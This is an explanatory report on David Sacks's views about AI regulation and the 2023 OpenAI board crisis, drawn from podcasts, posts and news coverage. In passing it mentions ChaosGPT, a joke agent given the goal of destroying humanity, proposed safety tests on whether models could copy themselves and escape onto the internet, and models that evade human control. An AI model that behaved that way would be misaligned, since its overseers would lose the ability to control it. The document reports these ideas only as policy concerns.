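# David Sacks on AI before the White House, 2023–2024

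## Who David Sacks was in 2023, and where he spoke about AI

David Sacks is an American software entrepreneur and venture capitalist who advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He held no public office in 2023 and 2024. He ran an investment firm, helped build a workplace chat product that used AI, and argued about the week's news on All-In, a podcast he hosts with three other investors. He made most of his comments about AI in those two years on the podcast or on X, formerly Twitter, which his friend Elon Musk bought in 2022.

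Trump announced the appointment on 5 December 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that the post was new and that Sacks was one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley.

### PayPal, Yammer and Craft Ventures

Sacks was born in Cape Town in 1972 and moved to Tennessee with his family when he was five. He studied economics at Stanford and later earned a law degree at the University of Chicago. At Stanford he worked on the Stanford Review, a libertarian newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel had founded. In 1995 he and Thiel published *The Diversity Myth*, a book arguing that universities used diversity to curb free speech. Both men later apologised for parts of it, according to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek (2024).

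Sacks made his name at PayPal, the online payments company, where he was chief operating officer until eBay bought it in 2002. Musk and Thiel were among its founders. He then produced the film *Thank You for Smoking*, a satire about lobbyists, before founding Yammer, a private social network for office workers. Microsoft bought Yammer for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2016 he spent ten months as interim head of Zenefits, a troubled seller of personnel software, and settled its disputes with insurance regulators across the United States.

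Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Craft buys stakes in young companies, mostly ones that sell subscription software to other businesses. In November 2023 it closed two new funds totaling $1.32 billion, with $712 million for early-stage companies and $608 million for more mature ones (FinSMEs, 2023). That brought the money it managed to $3.3 billion (Chowdhry, 2023, *Craft Ventures*).

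### His stake in AI

The new funds arrived during a rush of AI investment that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Carta's *It's been a tough year to raise VC* reports that, among startups that use Carta's software to track their shareholders, AI companies raised $754 million in the first quarter of 2023 in Series A rounds, usually a startup's first large sale of shares to venture investors. That was 58% more than in the previous quarter, while most of the venture business was shrinking.

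Sacks was enthusiastic about generative AI. In his statement on the new funds, which Chowdhry reprinted, he wrote of "the early innings of a profound new tech wave" and compared generative AI with the waves of cloud computing, mobile phones and social media. He had said much the same earlier that year at SaaStr, a conference for the subscription software industry. According to the investment blog VC Cafe, he said the industry had been waiting for something to speed up its growth, and generative AI seemed to be it. He expected the large technology and cloud companies to own the infrastructure. Craft saw another opening in "co-pilots", AI assistants made for a single profession, such as law, medicine or architecture.

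In *The AI Simple Stack* (2024), an article from that February, Craft Ventures wrote that it expected large companies to buy an AI model, a database that lets software search documents by meaning, and a retrieval tool that fetches the company's own data for the model to use. Craft made an investment that closely fits this description in August 2024. It joined three other firms in putting $5.5 million into Ragie, a startup whose service lets a language model draw on new information without retraining, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ragie launches with $5.5M in funding to ease RAG application development* (2024). Sacks co-wrote Craft's post explaining the deal.

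Other AI investments are harder to date. Craft Ventures' *Why We Invested*, the firm's list of its deals, includes $20 million for Replit, which makes AI coding tools, and a $14 million round that Craft led for Secoda, a search tool for company data. It also includes Endeavor.ai, which sells AI to manufacturers, and Vooma, which automates freight logistics. The entries have no dates, but the list appears to run from newest to oldest. Replit and Secoda are below Ragie, so Craft probably invested in both before August 2024. Endeavor.ai and Vooma are above it, so those investments may be later.

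Craft owned part of xAI, the AI company that Musk set up to compete with OpenAI. This holding matters most for Sacks's comments on OpenAI, but its date is the least well documented. *OpenAI’s nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) reported in December 2024 that Craft had invested an undisclosed sum, but did not say when. Six months earlier, Bloomberg Businessweek had listed Craft's investments in Musk's businesses as the Boring Company, Neuralink and SpaceX, without xAI. Craft may have invested later, or the list may have been incomplete. Sacks certainly still had an interest when he entered government, because a White House memo that Axios (2025) found in June 2025 showed him selling his holdings in xAI and Meta. According to Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*, he later said that he had also sold a stake in Groq, a maker of AI chips. So he had money in xAI by the end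 of 2024, but it is unproven whether he did in November 2023, when he was commenting on OpenAI's boardroom crisis.

Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report by the broadcaster NPR, gives a much larger figure of more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI that Sacks and Craft still held. Sacks answered on All-In that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that government service had cost him money. The count is a poor guide to what he owned two years earlier, because it dates from December 2025, when a great many software companies had some tie to AI. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of Sacks, singles out a few companies from the portfolio in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), including Replit and the defence contractor Anduril.

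Sacks also had his own AI product, a workplace chat app called Glue. He started the company in 2021 with Evan Owen, an engineer who had been working at Craft. Glue opened to the public on 14 May 2024 after months of private testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Co-Founded by David Sacks Officially Launches* (2024). It organises conversation by topic, and employees can bring an AI assistant into a discussion as they would a colleague. In *Introducing Glue*, Owen and Sacks (2024) argued that ChatGPT had shown how well AI works in a threaded chat, but that each person used it separately from their team. Glue cost $7 a month per user on an annual plan, according to Albergotti (2024), in *PayPal Mafia’s David Sacks on his new AI-powered work chat app*.

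Craft incubated Glue and funded it through several early rounds, according to Kowatek's *David Sacks reveals Glue, the AI company he’s been teasing*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. The headline refers to hints Sacks had been dropping on All-In. VentureBeat reported that Ragie's technology was already a core part of Glue when Craft announced its funding for Ragie. At launch, Glue used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 and chose between them according to the question, Bloomberg (2024) reported.

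Sacks was therefore a customer of the two companies whose influence on AI policy he most distrusted. The AI companies that Craft described in its posts mostly built products around models, and such firms benefit when many model suppliers compete and prices fall. A rule that left only a few large developers in business would have hurt them. Craft's stake in xAI gave it a different interest, since xAI trained large models itself and would have had to comply with any rule on training them.

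### All-In, and how politics reached it

The All-In podcast began in March 2020. Jason Calacanis, an investor in very young startups, usually moderates. The other hosts are Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya, who founded the investment firm Social Capital, and David Friedberg, who runs a holding company for food, farming and life-science businesses. Episodes come out weekly and often last more than 90 minutes. From 2022 the four also held an annual conference. When they advertised for a chief executive in autumn 2023, 240 people applied.

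In June 2024, Bloomberg Businessweek put the show's Spotify following at about 420,000. This is only a rough measure of reach, because it leaves out YouTube and Apple's podcast service and counts followers rather than listeners. The makeup of the audience probably mattered more than its size. The magazine called the podcast an influential part of what Silicon Valley reads and hears, and found that Republicans opposed to Trump were reluctant to discuss Sacks publicly, partly because they feared being berated on the show.

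In All-In's *E152*, an episode from early November 2023, Sacks explained how he had become a political commentator. He said he began by giving political opinions on the podcast each week, when he posted little about politics on Twitter. Listeners posted clips of the show there, and he had to correct misreadings and answer attacks, until politics and business had "all kind of bled together" in one account. He would have liked separate accounts for the two, so that people could follow whichever subject they wanted.

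The account is plausible, but it makes it sound as if other people started his political posting. He had been writing about politics since his student days and had given money to candidates of both parties for more than a decade. The podcast gave him an audience and a weekly occasion to take a position on whatever was in the news.

AI came up the same way. The chapter list for the same episode runs from Ukraine through the stock market, San Francisco office buildings and WeWork's bankruptcy to President Biden's executive order on AI, which the hosts discussed for about 21 minutes. The next chapter is about Silicon Valley's shift to the right. Sacks also mentioned the writing he did outside the show, which included a newsletter only about business and opinion articles on free speech and Ukraine, but nothing on AI. Readers have to piece together his arguments about AI from conversations and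 short posts, in which he was usually reacting to something that had happened in the previous few days.

### Transcripts and deleted posts

That makes the record awkward to use. Many All-In episodes circulate as speech-recognition transcripts, which can be unreliable. The transcript of E152, for example, has no speaker labels. Several people can talk within one paragraph, and one person's answer can run on into the next. The software spells Sacks as "Saks" in one place and "sex" in another, and turns Calacanis's nickname, J-Cal, into "Jay cow". Even a correctly spelled first name may not show who is meant, because two of the hosts are called David.

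Context often shows who is speaking. The passage about clips on Twitter is plainly Sacks's, because it follows a question put to him by name and the speaker goes on to describe an article on Ukraine that he had published that week. Elsewhere, a remark about regulation may come from any of the hosts, and only the surrounding talk or the recording can justify attributing it to Sacks. The job he later took makes it tempting to credit him with the most quotable remarks. His silence after another host's claim does not show that he agreed with it.

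The hosts also tease one another and exaggerate, which makes their remarks harder to interpret. Early in E152 they joke about which consumer product the podcast should sell, and one proposes a tequila. In June 2025 they released one at $1,200 a bottle. Because an offhand remark on this show can be a joke, a plan or both, a view Sacks repeated over several months deserves more weight than a single line.

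His posts on X are easier to attribute, but the set may be incomplete. Goldman reported that Sacks had apparently deleted some in which he said that he favoured faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's mission of creating human-level AI. He reportedly wrote that the possibility that the mission might succeed was "a reason for concern". The posts that remain may therefore understate his worries about advanced AI.

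### Terms

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Existential risk is the risk that AI, or something else, kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. People who worry about that risk usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it is a major funder of AI safety work. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it, and some of its members came to prioritise preventing existential risks over more immediate causes (Fortune, 2025). Its members disagree about policy. Some organisations close to the movement want heavy regulation or a pause in building new models, while others, such as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy,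 have mainly funded technical research. One of the movement's biggest donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

Regulatory capture is when firms shape the rules that govern them to benefit themselves and disadvantage newcomers. An open model is an AI model whose trained weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, run and alter.

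### Timeline

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- 14 May 2024: Glue opens to the public.
- 6 June 2024: Sacks endorses Donald Trump and hosts a fundraiser for him in San Francisco.
- 5 December 2024: Trump names Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

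## Regulating AI before harm occurs: his case against licensing and Biden's order

Sacks argued against new AI regulation on the All-In podcast in April, May and November 2023. In the spring he objected that nobody knew enough to write good rules and that the largest AI companies would shape them. In November, discussing President Biden's executive order on AI, he predicted that software founders would end up asking Washington for permission to start a company.

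### An FDA for AI, and Altman's licences

In the 14 April episode, the hosts spent about 35 minutes on how to regulate AI, according to the chapter list in Metacast's *E124* (2023). They had been discussing AutoGPT, a new program that let a language model write its own task list and work through it. Someone had already made a tongue-in-cheek version, ChaosGPT, with the goal of destroying humanity. Palihapitiya wanted a body to vet AI models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before companies can sell them, according to Summify's *E124*. Sacks thought it was too early. "We don't even know what to regulate," he said, in the wording of All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E124* (2023). Friedberg doubted that regulators could control software that people can write anywhere in the world.

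Both summaries are machine-generated, so the quotation may be inexact. Neither includes any concession by Sacks about the dangers. His objection is compatible with one, because "too early" is a reason to delay that no longer applies once the dangers become clear. In posts he apparently deleted from X, he expressed more unease about human-level AI than either summary attributes to him.

A month later, on 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to regulate AI. He appeared before a Senate subcommittee with an IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*). Altman said government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI (O'Brien (2023), *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed a new agency that would license work on models above a certain level of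 capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. He said the scheme should not slow down small startups or open-source projects.

The All-In hosts discussed the testimony three days later. According to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E129* (2023), Sacks said Altman had gone "straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture". The episode's chapter list, in Metacast's *E129* (2023), includes the phrase "preemptive regulation", and Sacks made a similar complaint in November.

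Econlib, an economics website, argued that OpenAI could protect its profits by continually improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by getting the government to limit the number of competitors. That explains how OpenAI might gain from licensing, but it is weak evidence of why Altman proposed it. By May 2025 he had changed his tone, telling senators to keep doing what had worked and avoid a "silly mistake" (Fortune (2025)). If licensing was a plan to entrench OpenAI, Altman did not press it for long. He may equally have been following the politics of the day both times.

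### The argument of November 2023

The hosts discussed Biden's order in E152, a few days after he signed it. Put in order, Sacks's argument ran like this:

1. The order convicts AI of a "pre-crime". It describes a "parade of horribles" and has officials guide the technology to prevent them, although none has happened.
2. Early computers aroused similar fears. Sacks borrowed this point from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who had gone back to old books with titles such as *The Assault on Privacy* and *The Rise of the Computer State*. No president issued an order to guide the microprocessor. Had one done so, IBM would have helped write the rules and the industry would have fallen short of its potential.
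3. Lobbyists for large technology companies shaped the order. Closed developers such as OpenAI want to "pull up the ladder" before open models gain momentum.
4. Many agencies will now write rules. Companies will be unable to keep up and will beg for a single regulator, a "federal software commission" like the agencies that oversee drugs and telecommunications.
5. Every technology company is adding AI to its products, so that commission will regulate software in general. Two people in a garage will no longer be able to start a company without permission.

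Sacks thought politicians might bring this about without planning it, because they believed in central guidance of the economy or because regulation attracted campaign contributions.

Friedberg objected for a different reason. He wanted the government to regulate outcomes rather than "systems and methods", for instance by punishing anyone who used software to impersonate another person for fraud. He said rules tied to a model's size would look like "medieval literature" in three years. Palihapitiya also disliked the order, but still favoured something like the FDA. He would have treated most AI as ordinary software and made companies test a few risky uses in a controlled setting before selling them. His plan was a form of advance approval, so Sacks's case against requiring permission applied to his co-host's plan as well as to Biden's.

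### Pre-crime and the reporting rule

The firmest duty the order placed on AI companies was to report, and it did not ban any model or require developers to get a licence or wait for approval. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models about their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set a better definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

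The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. The hosts passed over this, though it gave them a better argument against the order than pre-crime did. Congress had never voted to make AI developers report to the government, and Biden was using a law about wartime production to make them do it. Friedberg introduced the order as largely voluntary, but its most important clause, the reporting requirement, was mandatory.

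"Pre-crime" comes from *Minority Report*, a story in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. A duty to report is much milder than arrest. Sacks was right that the gravest harms the order addressed were still predictions: help with making biological or chemical weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control. But the order also dealt with harms that had already happened, including discrimination by software that employers and landlords used.

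Whether regulators should wait depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, a court can award damages and a legislature can change the rules, but neither can undo an epidemic that a model helped someone start. This is why governments inspect aircraft and nuclear reactors in advance. Near the end of the segment, one of the hosts, probably Sacks, answered that regulators were guessing at problems and should wait for them to emerge, which would also give the industry time to find solutions. Waiting works if AI's early failures are small enough to learn from. People who worry about existential risk doubt they will be, and nothing in E152 addresses that doubt.

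### What happened with early computers

The comparison with the microprocessor leaves out several laws. In 1970 Congress regulated credit files, in 1974 it regulated the personal records that federal agencies keep, and in 1986 it regulated computer break-ins. Fear of computers contributed heavily to all three laws. They restricted what people did with computers but left manufacturers free to build them, so the history supports Friedberg's preference for regulating conduct more than it supports leaving a new technology alone.

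Washington did set limits by computing power in one area, exports. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 was fast enough to fall under restrictions meant for supercomputers. This was a good precedent for the hosts' complaint that technical thresholds become outdated. Biden's order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly.

### Capture and open models

Sacks said that a big part of the order applied to open-source software. But in the one section specifically about open models, Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report. The report, published in July 2024, advised against restricting open models at that time and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

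The reporting rule did not exempt open models, but none of Meta's had used enough computation in training to reach its threshold. The largest, which Meta released the same month, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the threshold. If OpenAI's lobbyists wanted the order to stop open models, they mostly failed.

Sacks cited no document and named no lobbyist to support his account of how the order came about. The closest thing to firsthand evidence came from Palihapitiya, an investor, who said he had met the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, early in the process and that many "very famous people" had been heard later. Palihapitiya's remarks show that well-connected people, including him, had access.

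Investors who opposed regulation had interests too. At the All-In Summit that September, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley got the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!", as Mollman reported in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (2023). Sacks cited the talk in E152. Two days after Mollman's report, Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, raised the same suspicion about people like Gurley. Sacks's firm backed startups that would gain from cheap models and light rules. That interest does not make his argument wrong, just as OpenAI's position did not make Altman's wrong, but Sacks questioned only his opponents' interests.

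### Twenty-nine agencies and one regulator

Sacks was about right on the size of the new White House AI council. The order named a chair and 28 other members, and let the chair invite more. But he described this as "29 different agencies promulgating the regulations", when the council's job was to coordinate. Its members included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the vice president's chief of staff, who do not write rules for software companies. He also said that the order directed the Federal Trade Commission to use its powers and required the Federal Communications Commission to think about radio spectrum, but the order only "encouraged" these independent agencies to consider acting.

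Other clauses the hosts criticized were narrower than they sounded on the show. Friedberg called watermarking an assault on free speech, and asked whether a Pixar film or an auto-tuned song would count as AI. The order required Commerce to study ways of labelling synthetic content and write guidance, and required the White House budget office to issue guidance on labelling the government's own material. It did not require film studios or musicians to watermark anything. The hosts also said that models would have to account for diversity, equity and inclusion, but the equity section was mainly about discrimination in policing, public benefits, hiring and housing, and set no rules on what views a model should express.

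One of the hosts, again probably Sacks, complained that a company would be a security threat if it employed foreigners to build AI and would violate their civil rights if it didn't. The relevant clause concerned foreign customers who rent American cloud computers to train large models. It did not cover hiring, and elsewhere the order tried to make it easier for AI specialists to immigrate.

Sacks's prediction of a single regulator still has some force, because businesses facing many overlapping rules often do ask for one set. But Altman asked for an AI agency five months before Biden's order, so overlapping federal rules cannot have been his reason. The pressure Sacks described came later, from state AI laws that the industry wanted Congress to override. By May 2025 a House committee had put a ban on state AI rules into its budget proposal, with no federal rules to replace them, as thezvi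 noted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. In office, Sacks argued for a single national standard instead of fifty state ones.

### A startup and a frontier laboratory

Suppose two founders were building an assistant for lawyers in November 2023. They start with the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open model at the time, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model). Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

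6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

That is less than a hundredth of the reporting threshold. If the founders train the model further on 100 million tokens of legal text, they add about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is negligible. They have nothing to report and don't need anyone's permission, and the same is true if they pay to use OpenAI's model instead.

Founders would need roughly 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip to reach 10²⁶ operations, if the chip ran at 40% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, more than founders working in a garage would have. But the threshold for biological models was lower, at 10²³ operations. Reaching it would cost about $140,000 at the same prices, which a two-person biotech company could raise. Sacks did not mention this clause, though it was the one most likely to affect the founders he had in mind.

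Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting rule, so frontier laboratories had nothing to report in November 2023. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the reporting threshold. From late January 2024, a laboratory planning a training run above the threshold had to tell the government about it, describe its security and share its test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. A laboratory that had reported could train and release its model without waiting for a reply.

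### After the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Friedberg had said in E152 that the next administration could easily overturn it. In September 2024, Commerce had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it. Three days after the revocation, Trump told Sacks and two other advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order. Because the order lasted less than fifteen months, nobody can say whether it would have led to a federal software commission.

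Sacks made much the same case in August 2026, five months after he left his White House post, this time against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Models would wait in line for approval while China went ahead without such limits, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Amodei had started the argument with a long post on X answering another investor's criticism of Anthropic on All-In. He said in the post that Anthropic tried to support rules that burdened the leading developers and exempted smaller ones. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that China already regulates the labelling of AI content more strictly than the United States does. The restaurant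 example is a fair answer to the claim that regulation must destroy competition, but a weaker answer to the worry about queues, because a few months' delay matters more to an AI developer than to a restaurant.

Sacks was also wary of letting the industry regulate itself. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported that he warned on All-In that month of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks expected voluntary standards to become law, and he expected regulators to then demand the same safeguards from open models as from closed ones. He said developers of open models could not comply because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, which is the same reason others give for wanting limits on open models.

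In September Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, with an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. Sacks told them to slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary. He accused them of wanting a waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He still supported transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to a Chinese news report on his Bloomberg interview (凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). He also agreed with Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission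 under Biden, that developers should be liable for unsafe models.

This is more than he had offered in 2023, and closer to Friedberg's position in E152 than to his own. In the same interview he called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, the concentration he had feared from licensing happened without any federal licence. Amodei, in the post that Kahn described, attributed the concentration to the cost of computing power.

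The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to prevent harm greater than its assets, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. Liability may also burden developers of the open models Sacks wanted to protect. A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a dangerous fault and limit what it owes, while the developer of an open model could remain liable for as long as people keep using their copies.

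## Profit, nonprofit control and effective altruism: his reading of the OpenAI crisis

About two weeks after the All-In hosts discussed Biden's order, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then agreed within five days to take him back. Sacks blamed the company's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a profit-making business. He thought people with no money at stake made poor guardians of a company or a dangerous technology. His argument in November 2023 was about profit, though by 2025 he was describing effective altruism as the force behind a political campaign to regulate AI.

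### The board and the company under it

Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. They feared that Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before, might monopolise the technology, according to Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

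In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

Six people sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had left in March, which tilted the board away from business.

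On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he then quit. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned with a new board made up of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

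### What Sacks said at the time

In a post on X that first weekend, which Lichtenberg quoted, Sacks called for OpenAI to "undo all the shenanigans." He wanted Altman to get his job back, "founders and investors who have skin in the game" to replace the directors, and the nonprofit to become an ordinary corporation. He also wanted Musk to receive shares for the $40 million or more he had given OpenAI at the start, which would have given Musk a stake in a competitor of xAI.

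On 20 November he was a guest on This Week in Startups, a podcast that his co-host Calacanis also runs. According to the chapter list for the episode, *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023), he explained why the crisis was unprecedented in Silicon Valley. Later chapters cover the board's handling of it, Altman's "misaligned incentives packages (or lack thereof)", and "why you shouldn't innovate on corporate structure". Altman's incentives were an issue because he held no shares in OpenAI.

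Calling the OpenAI staff's threat to resign unprecedented was too strong. In 2000 Sacks was among the PayPal executives who threatened to resign unless the board replaced Musk as chief executive, and the board replaced him. OpenAI's case differed in scale, and its staff were trying to restore a chief executive.

Sacks gave his fullest account of the crisis in All-In's E155, on 1 December. By then Reuters had reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems and was considered by some staff to be a step towards AGI. Sacks favoured the theory that this letter had alarmed the directors. He called them incompetent even if they had a good reason for firing Altman, because they had not given one. Employees had been posting hearts on X in support of Altman while threatening to leave, which Sacks saw as an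 "iron fist" in a velvet glove. He predicted that Altman would end up with full control.

### Q*, competence and control

The theory about Q* has not held up. Emmett Shear, whom the old board had appointed as interim chief executive, had already said on 20 November that the directors did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired to investigate, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust. It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances as causes. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who commissioned the review had gained their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. But the people who removed him also describe a dispute about honesty.

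In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also accused him of giving them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of the dispute. Altman said he disagreed strongly with her recollection. Earlier that month he had told the All-In hosts that he objected to the old directors' decisions but had never doubted their commitment to safe AGI.

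Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, and a separate memo about Brockman. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, describes about seventy pages of Slack messages, which Sutskever sent in a disappearing format because he was afraid of Altman. In one example, reported by the Wall Street Journal and relayed in Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, Altman allegedly said, falsely, that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

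Sacks's criticism of the board's competence held up better. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without warning the people most affected, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. Sutskever also testified that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience. Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had found out. That may justify their silence before the firing, but it does little to justify the days of silence afterwards, when the staff were deciding whom to believe. The directors had reasons and evidence, but they lost partly because they shared neither with the employees.

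The prediction about control was half right. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and after the staff letter any director would hesitate to fire him again, but his legal position is weaker. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues profit but must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the company and remained formally in charge, with the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and neither Altman nor Musk received shares in the exchange. Investors gained ordinary shares without a cap on returns, much as Sacks had wanted.

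### Profit and predictability

OpenAI's founders had hoped that a nonprofit would develop AI more responsibly than a company seeking profit. In E155, Sacks argued that removing the profit motive does not make people noble, because they pursue other agendas instead, and that people who want profit are at least predictable. He concluded that nonprofit control could not solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people intend.

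Sacks is right that directors without shares may still want status, influence or the victory of a cause, and that outsiders may find it hard to tell which. But the usual case for nonprofits rests on incentives rather than good character. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits are useful where customers cannot judge what they are getting. The owner of a nursing home can profit by neglecting patients who are too frail to complain, whereas a nonprofit's managers cannot pocket the savings and so have less reason to cut care. In a 2009 review of 82 studies of nursing homes, 40 favoured nonprofits on every statistically significant comparison of quality, three favoured profit-making homes, and the rest were mixed. Safety work at an AI company is similarly hard for outsiders to inspect.

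Predictability helps anyone dealing with a company. A supplier or an investor can guess what a profit-seeking board will do next, whereas nobody outside OpenAI guessed what its directors would do on 17 November. Whether predictable conduct is also safe depends on what is profitable. A company racing its competitors will predictably be tempted to shorten its tests. Sacks had seen the pursuit of profit lead a company astray at Zenefits, where he was chief operating officer before he became chief executive. The founder had written a program that let employees skip part of the training California required for an insurance licence, which helped the fast-growing company put people to work sooner.

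The failure of one board is weak evidence against nonprofit control in general. In its summary, This Week in Startups compared the events at OpenAI with Apple's firing of Steve Jobs and with the scandal at Theranos, a blood-testing company that deceived its investors and patients. Apple and Theranos were both conventional companies. OpenAI's board was also small, had left seats empty, and had little experience of running large organisations, all faults that better drafting or recruitment could have fixed.

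In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from transferring control of AGI to a profit-making enterprise. The signatories pointed out that OpenAI's founding document commits it to benefiting humanity and rules out the private gain of any person. The next month, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. The nonprofit form had therefore given public officials the power to enforce OpenAI's purpose, which they would not have had with a conventional company.

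The staff letter is harder to interpret, because nobody can separate the motives behind its 700 signatures. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. Signing the letter fits Sacks's claim about predictability, since people with a great deal of money at stake acted in their financial interest. They had other motives, including loyalty to Altman and anger at receiving no explanation, and according to This Week in Startups, some held visas tied to their jobs.

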